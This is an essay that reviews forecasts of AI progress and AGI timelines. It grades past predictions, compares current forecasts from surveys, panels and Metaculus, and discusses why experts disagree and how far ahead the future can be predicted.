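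Long-range forecasts have rarely been graded systematically. In 2019 Muehlhauser looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found too little for a firm conclusion. Most old forecasts are too vague to grade, and few give probabilities. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research graded predictions by three science-fiction authors, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did best and Heinlein worst. Karnofsky, who had commissioned the work, judged the overall record to be fine, well above useless but well short of reliable. Three authors are a small sample, and people may remember them partly because some of their predictions came true.

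### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI would improve. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Over four months, 169 people made forecasts and discussed them in several stages (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 percent and the specialists at 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

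Events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 times, so one surprise does not refute that probability. But this was not the only surprise in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in 2023, AI researchers expected machines to need another 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a median answer of about 2054 from a similar survey in December 2024.

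OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the original version was more than 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean and passed the main technical checks by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. The institute that awards the prizes has not yet accepted the proof. If either result stands, the 2054 estimate was about 28 years too late.

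Todd graded other recent forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people on the same panel expected. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd concludes that only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to eighteen months.

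Grading forecasts before their deadline exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated progress. A forecast is shown to be too low as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but one that is too high can't be shown to be wrong until the deadline. Todd published in October, when some of the optimistic forecasts for December could not yet be proven wrong. The gaps in mathematics are too large for this effect to explain, but it weakens his claim that almost everyone predicted too little progress.

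The AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. Todd cites its August 2026 estimate that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At 80 percent, the world would have been about three months behind after sixteen months. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. This is a good record for a forecast that many people thought extreme, but nobody can yet grade the scenario's most important claims, which are about automated research and its consequences from 2027 onward.

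### Current dates and what they are dates for

The next table compares the main current forecasts. The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which describes a panel of specialists and superforecasters. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the group's latest results, which appeared in September 2026 but are based on answers from December 2024. Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts, and its figures here are from July 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026.

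| Forecaster | What has to happen | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
| AI Impacts survey, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2042 |
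| AI Impacts survey, occupations | Machines could fully automate every occupation | The same | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of language, mathematics and video-game tests | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes harder tests, including a long conversation test and assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
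| Lifland and colleagues, all expert work | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | The same | 35–65% before 2028 |

None of these targets is as demanding as superintelligence. Most are versions of human-level AI, and some are much stricter than others.

Other public forecasts don't define their target. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review from an investment firm, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade that prediction a year later. The report does grade its own predictions, and rated two of the previous year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

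### How wording and conditions move the date

The AI Impacts survey's dates for the automation of all tasks and all occupations were 56 years apart. They should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why the gap is so large. People may picture a chatbot when they read "tasks" and a surgeon or a plumber when they read "occupations". Respondents were also supposed to consider whether automation would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it, but many may have found this hard.

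Because of this gap, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against quoting a single median year. It pools the answers to both questions and gives a 20 percent chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Individual experts differ even more, with the middle half giving probabilities between 1 and 60 percent for 2048.

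Forecast dates also depend on how the target is defined. Metaculus's two dates are four years apart, probably in part because the target with the later date requires a robot that can handle small parts.

Some forecasts depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. The institute's panel gives 2050 as the median year if AGI arrives before 2100, but it puts the chance of that at only 80 percent, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 percent. On the panel's other figures, the chance is about 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065, so it reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. The forecasts from Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If someone gives an event a 50 percent chance of happening before 2028 without a slowdown, but also sees a 40 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, their overall probability is 30 percent.

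The panel's target is also complicated by its dependence on when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The institute's first report, in 2025, misled readers about a similar question. The institute had asked panelists to predict which of three scenarios for 2030 other panelists would choose, but the report presented their answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The institute corrected this after readers of its post *Introducing LEAP* objected.

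Differences in definition cannot explain all the disagreement. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for machines doing every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The panel gave a later date, 2050, for an easier target: doing 90 percent of office tasks at up to five times the cost of people. Differences in the people surveyed and the questions asked must account for the rest. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the panel's first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

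Who answers a survey could bias it in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Only about 10 percent of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people invited by mistake. But the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to and tend to expect faster progress.

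The answers also depend on when the survey was done. On the tasks question, the 50 percent date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Forecasters who know they keep revising in the same direction should consider making the next revision now. However, more than half of the change in the date came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, so the change may reflect one large surprise more than a steady bias.

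### Shorter dates in the autumn of 2026

Several well-known forecasters brought forward their predicted dates for AGI in October and November. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and would test it by training it only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). His colleague Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, Inc. Russia reports.

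In the same month, 22 percent of 103 AI researchers polled by the publication Cybernews said that AGI already exists, but 52 percent said that it would require a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

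Forecasts at the AI Futures Project changed the most abruptly. In August its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, saw a 50 percent chance at the time of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November he and his colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

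Their main reason was the evaluation organisation METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, and that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

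METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. Raising the speed-up to the power 0.8 reproduces the figure of 1.7, and the same calculation for METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4. The lower figure would be a useful improvement in tools, while the higher would suggest an already strong feedback loop. Lifland and colleagues also used several simple extrapolations, most of which point to 2027 and one to mid-2028. Several of these rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues warn that the modelling may contain errors and that they don't yet know why their earlier model failed. A model that has just been badly wrong is a poor basis for confidence in its new date, even if the error was a good reason to expect AI sooner.

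Forecasters can also use public dates to influence others. Hassabis acknowledged that he had used some urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously, and Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause. Outsiders should give more weight to the evidence behind a date than to the number of prominent people who repeat it, though these motives don't make the forecasts wrong.

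### Forecasts of effects

The best available forecast of how much AI will change daily life, rather than when it will gain a given capability, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8, of the century, such as electricity; and level 9, of the millennium, such as farming. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

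On average, the experts gave level 8 a 35 percent chance, level 9 24 percent and level 10 11 percent. Combining levels 9 and 10, they gave AI a 35 percent chance of mattering at least as much as farming by 2040, which is close to the definition of a transformed future. The superforecasters gave those two levels a combined chance of about 32 percent. Members of the public expected considerably less.

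These answers don't fit well with the panel's dates. The experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20 percent, but gave a higher chance of an impact like that of farming by 2040. They may think AI can transform society before it meets the panel's strict definition of AGI. Part of the difference is statistical, because the AGI figures are medians, while the impact figures are averages, which a few very high answers can raise. The experts may also not have checked that their answers were consistent.

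Seventy-three percent of the experts expect AI to make people better at solving problems over the next 20 years, and 68 percent expect it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships in that time. The panel includes economists, but the institute's summary gives no separate figures for them. Economists who don't assume AGI will arrive, such as Acemoglu, have generally forecast much smaller effects on growth.

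Forecasters have predicted AI's economic effects more accurately than its capabilities. Todd notes that most correctly expected little change in GDP and employment by now. People whose forecasts for mathematics were years too slow were therefore roughly right about the economy. The small economic change so far fits the normal-technology view, but it would also fit a delayed effect.

Conditional forecasts can also show where people disagree. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters. It asked how likely AI was to compress six years of progress into two, with the progress between 2018 and 2024 as the benchmark. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the specialists' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent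 in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Much of their doubt therefore seems to have been about whether AI would become that capable, and less about what would happen if it did, though a survey of 18 people is weak evidence at most.

### Why the experts disagree

The political scientists Fisher and Severini argue that more technical knowledge would not settle such disagreements. They divide people in the debate into "transformationalists", who think that AGI is coming and will change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom consider it likely if development continues and superintelligence proves feasible. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth. Strong skeptics, such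 as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make useful long-range forecasts.

Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions. The first is whether something that isn't alive can be intelligent, and whether we could recognise its intelligence. The second is how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and how much of the past they should use to do so. The third is whether innovation speeds up further innovation, or whether new bottlenecks appear as fast as people remove old ones.

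Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but thinks that each new one starts a steeper curve, so progress as a whole stays exponential. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that progress as a whole also follows an S-curve. Modis's method has also produced wrong forecasts. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 percent of the population, but about 92 percent of Americans are now online.

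Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute is more philosophical than technical, and that its questions may never have complete answers. They also think surveys can produce credible-looking numbers that obscure philosophical assumptions. In 2014 Bostrom relied on polls of experts instead of Kurzweil's curves. But about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters, and people who believe in AGI are more likely to answer questions about it.

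Their account explains well why Kurzweil and Modis can study the same history for twenty years and still disagree. So far the data fit both curves. The account also fits people who refuse to consider AGI at all, since no new test score will change their minds.

The claim that the disagreement is purely philosophical is less convincing about the next few years. A machine's effects on the world depend mainly on what it can do, and that can be tested. For example, people can check whether it can prove a theorem without settling whether it truly understands mathematics, which may be a philosophical question. The dispute over innovation also has measurable parts, such as how much an AI model speeds up research and how easily extra thinking can replace extra computing power. Economists lack good data on these, but better data could help answer them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues changed their forecast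 by more than a year because of one estimate. They may have overreacted, but the change shows that their view depends at least partly on evidence.

Fisher and Severini are also right that anyone who says AGI is near has to defend an answer to all three questions. But anyone who expects life to stay much as it is has to answer them too, and the long-run case for transformation doesn't depend on exponential progress. Their argument therefore applies most strongly to people in either camp who are certain.

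### The traveller's destination

Forecasts usually get less accurate the further ahead they are made, but Bostrom points out that this isn't always so. It may be hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to predict that she will have reached her destination after five hours.

Some features of the far future are easier to predict than the near future. Physicists and astronomers can describe what will happen to the Sun over billions of years far better than anyone can predict next year's AI models. Similarly, nobody knows next year's economic growth rate, but growth of 2 percent a year cannot last another 10,000 years.

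If research continues and the technological completion conjecture is true, it may be easier to predict which capabilities people will eventually have than when, in what order or from which companies they will get them. Bostrom adds that it is often harder to foresee how people will use a capability than whether they will get it. Someone in 1903 could have used Tsiolkovsky's equation to conclude that rockets could reach orbit, but not that people would use satellites to navigate.

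People can also make modest predictions, by ruling out a scenario or showing that one set of probabilities is more reasonable than another, without naming the one future that will happen. Bostrom defends this kind of prediction against the scholars Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who argued that society can prepare for the future without accurate predictions by learning from experience and building resilient institutions. He replies that learning from experience helps only if the lessons will still apply, and that expecting them to apply is itself a prediction.

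The comparison with a traveller is imperfect because we can predict where she will be from her chosen destination and known route, and humanity has neither. It could go extinct, spread through space or settle into some lasting arrangement that nobody has imagined. Each of these might be hard to reverse, so someone could be nearly certain that human life will have left its present range in 100,000 years without knowing which outcome to expect.
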